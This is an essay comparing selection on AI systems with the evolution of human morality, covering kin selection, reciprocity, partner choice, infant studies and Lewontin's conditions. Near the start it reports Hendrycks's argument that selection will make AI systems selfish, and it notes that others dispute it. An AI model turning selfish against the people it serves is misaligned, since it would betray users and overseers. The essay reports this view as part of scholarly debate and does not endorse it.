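# Can selection on AI systems be compared with the evolution of human morality?

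## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison meaningful

Evolutionary accounts of morality explain the human capacity for moral judgement at least partly by natural selection, in which a population changes because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. AI developers also produce variants, test them, keep some and discard the rest, and several writers have drawn conclusions from this about the moral character of AI systems. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich dispute his argument in *The Selfish Machine*. One could also argue, more hopefully, that since evolution produced creatures capable of decency, selection among machines might do the same.

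Two cases show what is at issue. In the first, a tourist pays a shopkeeper with a fifty-euro note, thinking it is a twenty. Nobody else sees, and the tourist will never come back, but the shopkeeper points out the mistake. In the second, a user asks an AI assistant for a letter persuading pensioners to pay a release fee on a prize that does not exist. The assistant declines, explaining that the letter would defraud people.

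The two refusals look alike, but explaining them in the same way would require identifying the cause of the shopkeeper's honesty and finding the same cause, or one similar enough to have the same effects, in the assistant's history. It would also require specifying the effect being explained, because "refusing to cheat" can describe an outward act, a motive or a judgement, and these may have different causes even within one person.

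### Selection, altruism and the moral faculty

Fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies that a variant leaves, and the variant need not be biological. Boudry and Friederich describe natural selection as substrate-neutral, meaning that it can occur in any material where things vary, differ in fitness and pass on their differences. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970. Darwin had already applied natural selection to languages.

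A moral faculty includes the capacities to feel moral emotions, to judge acts right or wrong, and to be moved by those judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* treats judgement as central, and classes sympathy and helpfulness without it as "proto-morality". The entry also points out that the capacity to judge and the content of the judgements can have different origins. Natural selection may have produced the capacity while people work out the content by reasoning, roughly as they do in physics. Or the capacity may be a by-product of general intelligence, while evolved emotions still shape what people condemn. So evolution might explain why a shopkeeper can think of an act as wrong at all, but not why she believes that cheating a foreigner is as bad as cheating a neighbour.

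"Altruism" also needs defining, because biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. The extreme case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* is the sterile worker in an ant or bee colony, which has no offspring and spends its life helping to raise the queen's. Psychological altruism is concern for another's good for its own sake. Either can occur without the other, since an ant presumably intends nothing, and a person who helps a stranger out of kindness may not affect anyone's fitness.

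Selection can even produce the psychological kind. The entry gives an argument along the lines of the philosopher Elliott Sober's: if good care of children raises fitness, parents who really care about their children will leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. The shopkeeper's honesty could therefore be sincere and still have evolved because it helped earlier generations reproduce. Motives do not follow from a selection history in any simple way, and there is no obvious reason they should follow more readily for machines.

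### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model, the kind of program behind today's AI assistants, is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of mostly human text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue a swindler's letter about as easily as a sermon. Fine-tuning then pushes the model towards chosen behaviour. Developers may train it to imitate examples of good answers, or they may let it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model or an automatic check. An assistant that declines to write the pensioners' letter probably does so mainly because of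 fine-tuning, though it could hardly recognise a fraud without what it learned in pretraining. Developers also carry out selection in a more familiar sense when they train several versions of a model, test them, release one and drop the others.

### Process, product and trustworthiness

Asking whether training "is like evolution" conflates at least three comparisons. Comparing processes means asking whether the same kind of selection is at work in both histories. Comparing products means asking whether the resulting dispositions are alike, for instance whether the assistant's refusal would hold up against flattery, a plausible excuse or the certainty that nobody is watching. Comparing epistemic standing means asking whether the moral judgements that the two histories produce are equally trustworthy.

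One of these comparisons can succeed while another fails. Natural selection produced vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls when they see a predator, even though calling draws attention to the caller. It also produced cuckoos, which exploit other birds' readiness to care for whatever young are in their nests. So even if we proved that AI systems undergo selection exactly as animals do, we could not infer their character without knowing what that selection favours.

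Conversely, a pocket calculator and a bookkeeper reach the same totals by very different routes, and both deserve trust because each route depends on what the right total is. A lucky guesser might write down the same total without deserving trust. Similarly, a model might condemn fraud only because condemnations of fraud were common in its training text. It could then agree with the shopkeeper in every case without giving anyone an independent reason to believe those judgments. People disagree about whether the shopkeeper's judgments are any better justified. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, moral beliefs lack justification if selection explains them and did not track moral truth.

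Much of the confusion comes from the word "morality", which has two senses according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the empirical sense, it refers to the judgements, feelings and habits people actually have, and scientists can study where those came from. In the normative sense, it refers to how people ought to live. Comparisons of process and product use only the empirical sense. Epistemic standing concerns how the two senses are related, so evidence about training or evolution cannot settle it without a philosophical premise.

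### Dolphins, ichthyosaurs and two kinds of likeness

If the shopkeeper and the assistant turn out to have similar dispositions in some respect, how the similarity arose determines what it is evidence for. Biologists have a well-developed way of handling this.

Ichthyosaurs were marine reptiles that lived from about 248 to 94 million years ago. The earliest had flexible, lizard-shaped bodies, but by the Jurassic ichthyosaurs had deep, fish-like bodies and crescent-shaped tails. Dolphins, which are mammals descended from quite different land animals, evolved much the same shape long after ichthyosaurs went extinct. *A New Ophthalmosaurid (Ichthyosauria) from Svalbard, Norway* notes that textbooks often use the pair to illustrate convergence, which is similarity that arose independently under similar pressures. Homology is similarity inherited from a common source, and the flippers of these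 animals show both. The two lineages inherited the forelimb from a distant four-limbed ancestor but modified it into a flipper independently, so their flippers are homologous as forelimbs and convergent as flippers.

As Currie explains in *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, homology supports inferences along lines of descent. A palaeontologist who recognises a skull as a cat's can infer a good deal about the rest of the animal, because cats inherited a whole set of traits together. Convergence supports narrower inferences, from an environment to a single trait or from a single trait to an environment. An ichthyosaur's resemblance to a whale doesn't show that it suckled its young, and ichthyosaurs seem to have kept their hind fins, whereas whales lost their hind limbs. Currie quotes the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who calls similarities of function "shallow" because the more closely one examines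 the two things, the more they differ.

Even the narrow inference can go wrong. Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, tested whether the torpedo shape reduces drag by simulating water flow around digital models of nine ichthyosaurs and a bottlenose dolphin. Drag coefficients did not differ significantly between the early, lizard-shaped species and the later, fish-shaped ones, and at equal volume the later shape saved no energy in steady swimming. Body size mattered most (doubling an animal's length cut its drag per unit of volume by about 55%), and swimming style mattered too. The simulations treat each animal as a rigid body moving at constant speed, so the shape may have helped in some way that they leave out. But the likeness alone did not reveal the pressure behind it. The likeness may not even be due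 to selection pressure. *Body-axis organization in tetrapods* contrasts the view that selection keeps finding the same optimum with the view that an animal's development makes only a few forms available.

If the two refusals are convergent, perhaps because shopkeepers and AI companies both lose customers when they cheat, then their likeness is weak evidence about those pressures and even weaker evidence about anything else in the assistant. Currie points out that a match between trait and environment in a single lineage gives little reason to expect the same match elsewhere, and that the case is stronger when several unrelated lineages show it. So far there is only one clear instance of a full moral faculty, including judgement.

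If the assistant instead learned its refusal from human writing, the similarity is closer to homology, and the assistant may also have picked up other human traits, including excuses and blind spots. Currie allows this kind of comparative reasoning outside biology, provided there are counterparts to ancestry and adaptation. Both kinds of similarity may be present at once, as in the flipper.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

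An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. The two share some features, and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Thomas Reid reasoned this way in 1785 when he found it "not unreasonable" to expect life on other planets because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. Extra similarity can even weaken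 an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which may seem a reason to expect life on Mars. Today's Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the argument is weaker for today's Mars because cold makes life less likely.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The feature to be inferred must stand in a causal relation to the shared features, and no essential property or causal relation of the source may be known to be missing from the target. Physicists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, for example; in Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. (She also required observable similarities, a condition that seems too narrow, since mathematicians and physicists get good analogies out of shared structure alone.)

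Hesse's conditions are slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and conjectured that metal points would attract lightning too. This was reasonable, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points. The word "essential" also has no meaning until someone says what the property is essential for. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which is a good reason to conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, even though rectangles and boxes differ in something as basic as their number of dimensions.

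Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy starts from the connection within the source. There must be a clear link there between the shared features and the inferred one, a requirement he calls prior association. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. He calls this potential for generalization. In the geometrical case, we have to write out the proof about rectangles before we can see which properties of rectangles it uses and whether boxes lack any of them.

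In arguments about moral character, the relevant link is nearly always causal, so Hesse and Bartha together give a workable test. The shared features must be causally relevant to the inferred feature, and no known difference may break that link. An analogy that passes this test may still not establish much. Darwin thought the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which was enough to make the hypothesis worth testing against the facts.

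For example, someone might argue that humans became honest with strangers because people caught cheats and stopped dealing with them, and that AI systems will become honest because users will likewise abandon those that cheat. This argument depends on cheats being caught and losing business, so the relevant differences are whether users can tell when an assistant has misled them and whether their leaving affects which models a developer keeps. It doesn't matter to this argument that people are made of cells and assistants run on chips.

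The difference in material is relevant to another argument. Someone might argue that the shopkeeper speaks up because the thought of the tourist's dismay pains her, and that an assistant that refuses to defraud pensioners must feel something similar. In her case, a body and a nervous system connect the feeling to the behaviour. That difference may well be critical here, unless what matters about a nervous system is a kind of organisation that chips could share.

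## How selection may have shaped human moral psychology

A shopkeeper who points out a tourist's mistake gives up thirty euros that she could have kept. Natural selection looks like a poor explanation for such conduct, and biologists study the difficulty with a very simple model. Helping reduces the helper's number of offspring by c and increases the recipient's by a larger amount, b. If everyone in the population is equally likely to meet everyone else, helpers and non-helpers receive almost the same amount of help, but only helpers lose offspring by giving it. Non-helpers therefore leave more offspring, and helping dies out, even though everyone ends up worse off. With b = 3 and c = 1, members of a population of helpers gain 2 offspring each on average, while members of a population of non-helpers gain none.

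Helping can evolve only if enough of its benefits go to other helpers. In *Human cooperation*, Rand and Nowak (2013) call an arrangement that achieves this a mechanism, and they distinguish mechanisms from behaviours that themselves need an evolutionary explanation. For example, punishing cheats may keep other people honest, but it leaves the punisher worse off, so anyone who explains cooperation by punishment must also explain why people punish. In 2006, Nowak derived a short inequality for each of five mechanisms, which makes it fairly easy to see what each one requires.

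### Relatives and returned favours

William Hamilton showed in 1964 how selection can favour helping relatives. Relatives inherit many of the same genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help a sister can spread through the copies she carries. According to Hamilton's rule, help spreads when rb > c, where r is the probability that the two individuals share a gene through common descent, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and c is the number the helper loses by giving it. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so if the helper loses one offspring and the sibling gains three, rb is 1.5 and helping spreads. First cousins have r = 1/8, so rb is only 0.375, and a cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for helping to spread. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which rb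 equals c.

Kin selection is the obvious explanation for parental care and favouritism towards family, and perhaps for the belief that people have special duties to their relatives. The most striking evidence comes from insects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colony of bees or ants is typically one large family, and a genetic peculiarity makes sisters more closely related to each other than they would be to their own offspring. This could explain why sterile workers evolved, although the theory is complicated and has recently faced renewed criticism.

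People also help those who are not relatives, which is hard to explain by kin selection. The encyclopedia's example is someone who sends a cheque to UNICEF for children in Darfur. One reply is that the donor's concern is an old adaptation misfiring, like the taste for fatty food. Our ancestors may have met outsiders so rarely that a general concern for whoever was nearby mostly benefited kin and neighbours, and such a concern would have been simpler to evolve than one limited to those who deserved it. This may be right, but it could explain nearly any act of generosity, so donors' generosity is weak evidence for it.

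Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that help can also evolve between unrelated individuals who meet repeatedly, an idea now known as direct reciprocity. The usual model is a repeated game in which two players choose in every round whether to help each other, where helping has a cost c to the helper and a benefit b to the other player. A player using the strategy "tit-for-tat" helps in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. If w is the probability of another round, a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. Someone who never helps earns b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. Never helping therefore earns less than tit-for-tat if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the probability of another round must be greater than one in three.

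The condition means only that an established population of reciprocators can resist cheats. A lone reciprocator among people who never help loses out, because its first favours are never returned. In tit-for-tat, one mistaken refusal can also set off a long run of retaliation. A more generous variant, which overlooks a refusal with probability 1 − c/b (two times in three with these numbers), recovers from mistakes and can replace tit-for-tat.

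Trivers thought that emotions such as gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved to regulate exchanges of this kind. The idea is attractive because these emotions do seem to follow who owes what to whom. Opinions differ on how well the history supports it. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, described the role of kin selection and reciprocity in human evolution as close to established fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the area "largely speculative", because a model of how altruism could evolve does not show that it did evolve that way. The entry also reports Philip Kitcher's doubt that early humans played enough repeated one-to-one games for the familiar models to apply. In the shopkeeper's case, w is zero because the tourist will never return.

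### Reputation and the choice of partners

Reputation can sustain cooperation even between people who won't meet again. In indirect reciprocity, people who help others earn a good reputation, and third parties then help them. Suppose people help anyone except those they know to be cheats, and let q be the probability of knowing a given person's reputation. Honest people gain b − c from an exchange of favours, while cheats gain an average of b(1 − q), because only people who don't know their reputation help them. Honest people therefore do better when q > c/b. With the same numbers as before, more than a third of potential helpers must know a cheat's reputation.

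In experiments, people who help more tend to receive more help. This effect of reputation could explain why people gossip and guard their good name. It could also explain why they judge conduct that doesn't affect them, so it comes closer to explaining moral judgement than kin selection or direct reciprocity does. But people need language, or something close to it, to pass on who did what, and they need to agree on what counts as good conduct. If someone refuses to help a known cheat, for example, observers have to decide whether that was just or mean. A community could reward people for keeping a cruel custom as easily as for being kind. So reputation explains why people conform to a local standard better than it explains why the standard should favour honesty.

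It also doesn't explain why the shopkeeper was honest when nobody saw her. Ruse answers that working out the payoff every time would be slow and would need a much more powerful brain. Believing that some acts are simply right is a shortcut, and people who use it will sometimes be honest even when they gain nothing by it.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber start instead from the fact that people can often choose whom to work with. *Free to choose* contrasts this with "partner control", as in tit-for-tat, where a player tries to make a bad partner behave better. With partner choice, a player who gets a poor deal can leave. In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Baumard, André and Sperber argue that humans evolved in competition to be chosen for cooperative ventures. Anyone who offered too little would find no partners, and anyone who offered too much would attract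 partners who took advantage. The best strategy was therefore to share costs and benefits impartially, and they think the human sense of fairness is an adaptation to this situation.

Suppose two people gather nine kilos of food, six of which come from the better forager. If she gets only half, she can leave for a partner who will give her six. If she demands eight, her companion can leave for someone who will let him keep the three he gathered. Where partners are plentiful, only a six-to-three split gives neither a reason to leave. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) simulated populations whose members chose partners by how they proposed to divide what they produced, and found that selection favoured division in proportion to contribution. An analytical model and simulations with neural networks gave the same result.

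The evidence from people is mixed. Baumard and colleagues point to economic games in which participants take effort and talent into account when they divide money. *The costs of being consequentialist* describes a more direct test, in which participants learned how others had answered moral dilemmas and then played trust and cooperation games with them. Participants cooperated more with people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several, and chose them as partners more often, as one would expect if partner choice favoured a revulsion against using people. However, when the dilemmas concerned impartial help, participants did not cooperate more with people who rejected the consequentialist answer. Partner choice may therefore have shaped some moral intuitions but had little effect on other intuitions.

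Selection also may not have produced a real preference for fairness, since a concern for one's image would have been enough. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* gives the example of a community where people think it honest to give a low-born hunting partner no more than a third of the game. A hunter who preferred fair shares would give the partner more, and would lose meat without improving his own reputation. A hunter who wanted to look good and think well of himself would stop at a third. The objection is serious, but it assumes that people can tell fairly accurately what their neighbours will notice and approve of.

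Even if partner choice favours fair dealing, it may not explain morality. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, give better service when the larger fish can go to a competitor, but nobody thinks cleaner fish have a sense of justice. Warneken (2013), in *From partner choice to equity*, accepts much of the theory but finds that it doesn't explain what is specific to human moral thinking. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, thinks mutual benefit is only part of the explanation, and adds that individuals may compete to appear more generous than their rivals. Studies of other primates don't clearly show what is specific to humans either. Capuchin monkeys protest when a companion gets a better reward for the same task, and chimpanzees sometimes object even when they get the better reward themselves. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal see the beginnings of human fairness in this,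 but other researchers have explained the behaviour differently.

### Foraging together and competing by custom

Michael Tomasello tries to explain what was different about humans. He argues that at some point our ancestors could no longer get enough food alone. They had to hunt and gather with partners, and each partner then had a stake in the other's welfare, because a starving partner could not help on the next hunt. People who pursued a goal together came to see themselves as a "we", with roles that either could fill and standards that applied to both. Later, as groups grew and competed, these standards became norms for everyone in the group.

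An experiment that Katharina Hamann, Felix Warneken, Julia Greenberg and Tomasello published in 2011 fits the first part of this story. Pairs of three-year-olds obtained toys from an apparatus that gave one child more than the other. The child with more evened up the shares more often if the two had pulled the toys in together than if they had worked separately or simply found them. Chimpanzees in a comparable set-up did not show this effect. But adults have already been telling three-year-olds to share, and a child's reaction to joint work cannot establish how people divided a carcass several hundred thousand years ago. The archaeological record offers little evidence on that either. Wolves and lions also depend on joint hunting, so interdependence must have combined with something else, presumably the human ability to form shared plans.

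Biologists have long disputed the role of group competition in evolution. Helpers lose to non-helpers within each group, but groups of helpers may grow faster than other groups. In Nowak's simplest model, a group that reaches the maximum size n may split in two, and each split eliminates another group, keeping the number of groups at m. Helping can evolve if b/c, the ratio of the benefit of helping to its cost, is greater than 1 + n/m. If the ratio is 3, n has to be less than twice m, so groups of up to twenty would need more than ten groups competing. In practice, migration makes it harder for helping to evolve, because non-helpers who move into a cooperative group bring in genes that undermine cooperation, and the groups soon become genetically alike.

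Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that culture gets around this difficulty. Newcomers can't change their genes, but they do learn local customs, and people who punish or shun nonconformists give them good reason to. Groups can therefore remain different in their norms even when people move between them constantly. Norms that help a group to feed itself, settle disputes or win wars may then spread through conquest, through migration towards successful groups or through imitation. No one's genes have to change at any stage, although over a long period such norms could favour people who learn rules readily and feel shame at breaking them. (According to a related hypothesis, human self-domestication, groups also bred a less aggressive species by killing or excluding their most violent members.)

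The best-known evidence that norms of fairness vary across societies comes from Henrich and colleagues' study of fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half in the whaling village of Lamalera in Indonesia. People offered more in societies where they traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation to make a living.

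But this doesn't show that competition between groups produced the differences. Whalers who need a crew and farmers who work mostly with their families have different opportunities and different partners, so partner choice could also explain much of the variation. Evidence about punishment doesn't clearly support the theory either. In a comparison of cities around the world published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found that participants in some cities punished people who had contributed generously to a common fund, as well as those who had contributed little. A community can use punishment to maintain almost any custom. The theory also requires that groups with better customs replaced other groups, or that other groups copied them, often enough to matter, and this is very hard to check for most of prehistory.

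### Do infants prefer helpers?

If selection built some moral evaluation into the mind, signs of it might appear before children have learned much. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up and a third pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants these two, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence of an innate moral sense.

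A much larger study did not reproduce the result. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and analyzed data from 567. In the hill scene, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. The journal published a correction to the paper later in 2025. Because the sample was large and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, the preference in the hill scene is unlikely to be nearly as strong as it first appeared.

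The effect may still appear in other scenes. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 infants a puppet show over a video call. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit gave it back while another ran off with it, four times each. The infants then saw both rabbits side by side for thirty seconds, and looked at the helper for an average of 10.06 seconds and at the other rabbit for 6.58. Twenty-two of the 24 looked longer at the helper. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that find an overall preference for helpers even when they include the failed replications.

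The preference weakened when a rabbit broke its pattern in just one of five acts. Infants still looked longer on average at the more helpful rabbit (12.01 seconds against 9.64), but its share of their looking time did not differ reliably from half, and only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at it. When the odd act came first, the researchers detected no preference.

These infants were older than most in the 37-laboratory study, they watched a different scene, and the researchers measured looking instead of reaching, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. It is unclear whether either measure captures anything moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* describes experiments on the possibility that infants take help as a sign that one character cares about another, rather than as a sign of good character. An infant could keep track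 of who cares about whom without having any view about how anyone ought to behave. Infants have also been fed, carried and comforted for eleven months by this age, so they may have learned what to expect of helpers from experience.

### Is moral judgement an adaptation?

The mechanisms so far explain why people might care about each other, repay favours or protect their reputations, but none of them directly explains the thought that cheating would be wrong. Kitcher tries to explain it in three stages, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the first, early humans lived in mixed groups, somewhat like chimpanzees, and weak individuals gained from forming coalitions. A blind tendency to respond to an ally's wishes served them better than calculation, which was beyond them. But this altruism was fragile and selfish impulses often broke it, so members of a group had to spend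 a lot of time making peace. Chimpanzees, for example, groom each other far more than hygiene requires. In the second stage, people acquired the capacity to guide their behaviour by rules, backed by guilt and resentment, which allowed larger and more stable groups. In the third, thousands of years of cultural change turned these rules into the moral systems we know.

Richard Joyce holds that natural selection favoured the capacity for moral judgement itself, though his hypothesis does not settle which acts people condemn. He observes that cooperation usually benefits people in the long run, while the rewards of cheating are immediate. Someone who knows only that honesty is prudent may therefore give in to temptation, and is more likely to resist if she also thinks that she must not cheat and would feel guilty if she did. On this view, moral judgement evolved because it guarded against weakness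 of will and so helped people keep their cooperative partners.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises several doubts about Joyce's account. One is that temptation isn't limited to cooperation. People also had to store food and build shelters before the weather turned, and those who put it off could die. If weakness of will called for a special kind of judgement in dealings with others, it should have called for one in these tasks too. Perhaps it did, since the thought that one really shouldn't have another slice of pie seems to work in much the same way. But in that case people evolved a capacity to follow many kinds of norms, and Joyce's account gives no reason to single out moral ones.

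Joyce also relies on evidence that children everywhere distinguish moral rules from conventions. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his students found that American children make this distinction from about age three. They treat hitting as wrong whatever the teacher says, but think that rules about things like clothing depend on authority. Later work complicates this evidence considerably. Richard Shweder found that Indians treated many matters of food, dress and sex as moral that Americans treated as conventional. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about harmless but disgusting acts, such as a man having sex with a chicken carcass before cooking and eating it. The Brazilians tended to call the act immoral, while the Americans found it disgusting but merely unconventional. Daniel Kelly and colleagues found that people's judgements of even whipping and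 slavery could depend on whether an authority had permitted the practice. In some studies the distinction did not appear until the late teens.

This evidence weakens Joyce's argument but doesn't refute his hypothesis. An evolved trait can develop late, as beards do, and he never claimed that everyone would condemn the same things. But many of the acts people condemned in these studies have no obvious connection with cooperation, which the capacity supposedly evolved to protect. Brain imaging hasn't supported his hypothesis either. In nearly all the imaging studies, moral judgement involves several areas of the brain, whereas a dedicated mechanism would have been some evidence for a dedicated function. Natural selection could still have put existing mechanisms to a new use.

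The main alternative is that moral judgement is a by-product. Francisco Ayala argues that people who can foresee the consequences of their actions, compare outcomes as better or worse, and choose between them will inevitably make moral judgements. He thinks selection favoured these abilities because they were useful for making tools and planning hunts, and morality came with them. Jesse Prinz gives emotion a larger role. In his account, parents teach children what to condemn by drawing on human anger, disgust and sadness, and on the ability to imitate others and remember rules. He thinks people could acquire a morality this way without any faculty that evolved for the purpose.

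Machery and Mallon, in *Evolution of Morality* (2010), point out that "morality evolved" can mean at least three things: that some components of moral psychology evolved, such as particular emotions; that a general capacity to learn and enforce norms evolved, including norms of etiquette and ritual; or that specifically moral judgement evolved as a distinct kind of thinking. They find the first two claims fairly well supported but see no adequate evidence for the third. Stich, in *Did religion play a role in the evolution of morality?*, goes further. Philosophers and psychologists have tried for seventy years to say what separates moral judgements from other normative judgements, and he suspects that they have failed because there is no such special class, in which case Joyce's hypothesis is about something that doesn't exist.

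The case against a distinct moral faculty looks stronger than the case for one, mostly because the evidence for such a faculty has weakened. That weakening is not itself evidence that morality is a by-product. Few people deny that every known society has norms and that people get angry when others break them, and a trait so widespread and useful may well owe something to selection. But universality alone doesn't settle the question, because learned practices such as using fire are also found in every known society.

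### Innate principles or learned ones

Marc Hauser and John Mikhail argue that much of the content of morality is innate as well. Noam Chomsky had argued that children learn to speak from such limited evidence that they must already have some grammatical principles, and Hauser and Mikhail make a similar claim about right and wrong. They often cite trolley problems. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but few think it permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. People make such judgements quickly and often can't justify them. Mikhail infers that they unconsciously apply principles nobody taught them, such as one that treats harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. Cosmides, Guzmán and Tooby, in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, also trace moral intuitions to evolved programs, but they posit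 several specialised ones for different kinds of social situation.

The main question is whether children really have too little evidence to learn such principles, and Shaun Nichols has shown that they may need less than one would think. Suppose a child hears of five things that people must not do, and all five are actions, such as hitting or stealing. The rule behind these examples might forbid only causing harm, or it might also forbid allowing it. If adults were enforcing the wider rule, half of all violations of it were failures to prevent harm, and the examples were a random sample, the chance that all five would be actions would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Under the narrower rule, all five would certainly be actions. The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by 32 to 1, and a child sensitive to such patterns could learn to distinguish doing harm from allowing it even if no adult ever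 mentioned the distinction.

Peter Railton explains intuition in general as a product of learning. He thinks emotions are part of a system for learning what to expect and how to value it, and that people use this system to build up a rich sense of how actions turn out and how others will feel about them. A person who recoils from pushing the man off the footbridge may be drawing on a lifetime's knowledge of what people who do such things are like. If so, her inability to explain the judgement is no more mysterious than a driver's inability to explain how he knew the car ahead was about to turn.

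Both learning accounts still need something innate. Nichols's child has to look for rules and consider the right candidates, and Railton's learner has to care about some outcomes before she can learn to care about others. Nativists can also give culture a large role, just as Chomsky's theory of innate grammar allows for thousands of languages. So the disagreement is mainly about whether anything innate is specifically moral. The learning accounts show that children could acquire certain moral intuitions without innate moral principles, which is weaker than showing that they do.

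So at least three processes probably contributed to the shopkeeper's honesty. Genetic selection over many thousands of generations may have given her the capacity for guilt, a concern for what people think of her and a readiness to pick up rules. Cultural change over centuries produced the rule that a merchant must not cheat strangers, which many societies have lacked. She learned that rule from her parents, customers and her own mistakes, and perhaps decided on reflection that a foreigner's money matters as much as a neighbour's.

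These histories favour different things. A gene spreads if its carriers leave more offspring, but a norm can spread if people admire or fear those who follow it, whatever its effect on family size. Priestly celibacy has lasted for many centuries although celibate priests leave few children. So "selection favoured honesty" could mean that honest people had more descendants, that the norm of honesty gained more followers, or that honesty benefited one person often enough to become a habit. Anyone who argues from the evolution of human morality to the character of AI systems has to specify which of these they mean. An argument based on genetic selection alone leaves out much of what probably made the shopkeeper honest with a stranger.

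## Whether AI systems undergo selection in the biologist's sense

It is even harder to say what selection acts on for AI systems than for human honesty, because it isn't obvious what would count as an individual, a parent or a generation.

The usual starting point is Lewontin's conditions, which require that the members of a population vary, differ in fitness and pass on their differences. Lewontin's 1970 version referred to bodies and behaviour, but his 1985 version kept only three abstract principles. Boudry and Friederich point out that these principles don't restrict where the variation comes from or why some variants reproduce more. Planned breeding can therefore satisfy them, as can natural selection during a drought.

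Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, since there are many of them, some succeed more than others, and people retain and copy some of their features. In a shorter version of their essay for an online forum, Boudry and Friederich agree, noting that models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from each other, that GPT-3 descends from GPT-2, and that the companies with the best systems win the race. Each example is reasonable, but the first is about variation among models, the second about descent within a product line, and the third about competition between companies. All three conditions have to hold of the same population, so these examples don't show that AI systems undergo selection.

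### Candidate populations

During a training run, a language model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) change slightly at each step. Successive versions of the model differ, and each closely resembles the one before, which looks like heredity. But normally only one version exists at a time, and each leaves exactly one successor, so none is fitter than another. A training run is therefore more like the growth of one organism, or perhaps its learning, than the evolution of a population. One exception is population-based training, a method from 2017, in which developers train many models in parallel and periodically replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones, slightly changing the copies' training settings. Variation, heredity and differences in fitness are then all present.

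Developers also save copies of a model as training proceeds, and these can form a population too. Suppose a company fine-tunes four copies of one pretrained model on different examples. One of the four refuses to write fraudulent letters but will still write ordinary sales letters, and the company makes the next round of copies from that one. The four variants differed, one left all the descendants, and the descendants started with its exact parameters. This is selection, although with four individuals and two or three rounds, chance and the developers' changes probably explain more of the result than selection does. The population is much larger when a company publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then fine-tune a copy and publish it for others to build on. Saved versions that stay in storage only record how one model changed during training, so they don't evolve.

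Products compete for customers, and Boudry and Friederich think that many markets satisfy Lewontin's conditions. What a product inherits is less clear. A company may pretrain the next version of its assistant from scratch, so that it contains none of the old version's parameters. The new version still inherits a training recipe, much of the data, the tests and perhaps a written description of how it should behave. If the old assistant refused a request, the new one probably will too, because the same people trained it towards the same standard. It is also unclear whether products reproduce, because an assistant that gains a million users has grown without necessarily having offspring. Boudry and Friederich similarly count empires as a marginal case of natural selection, because empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

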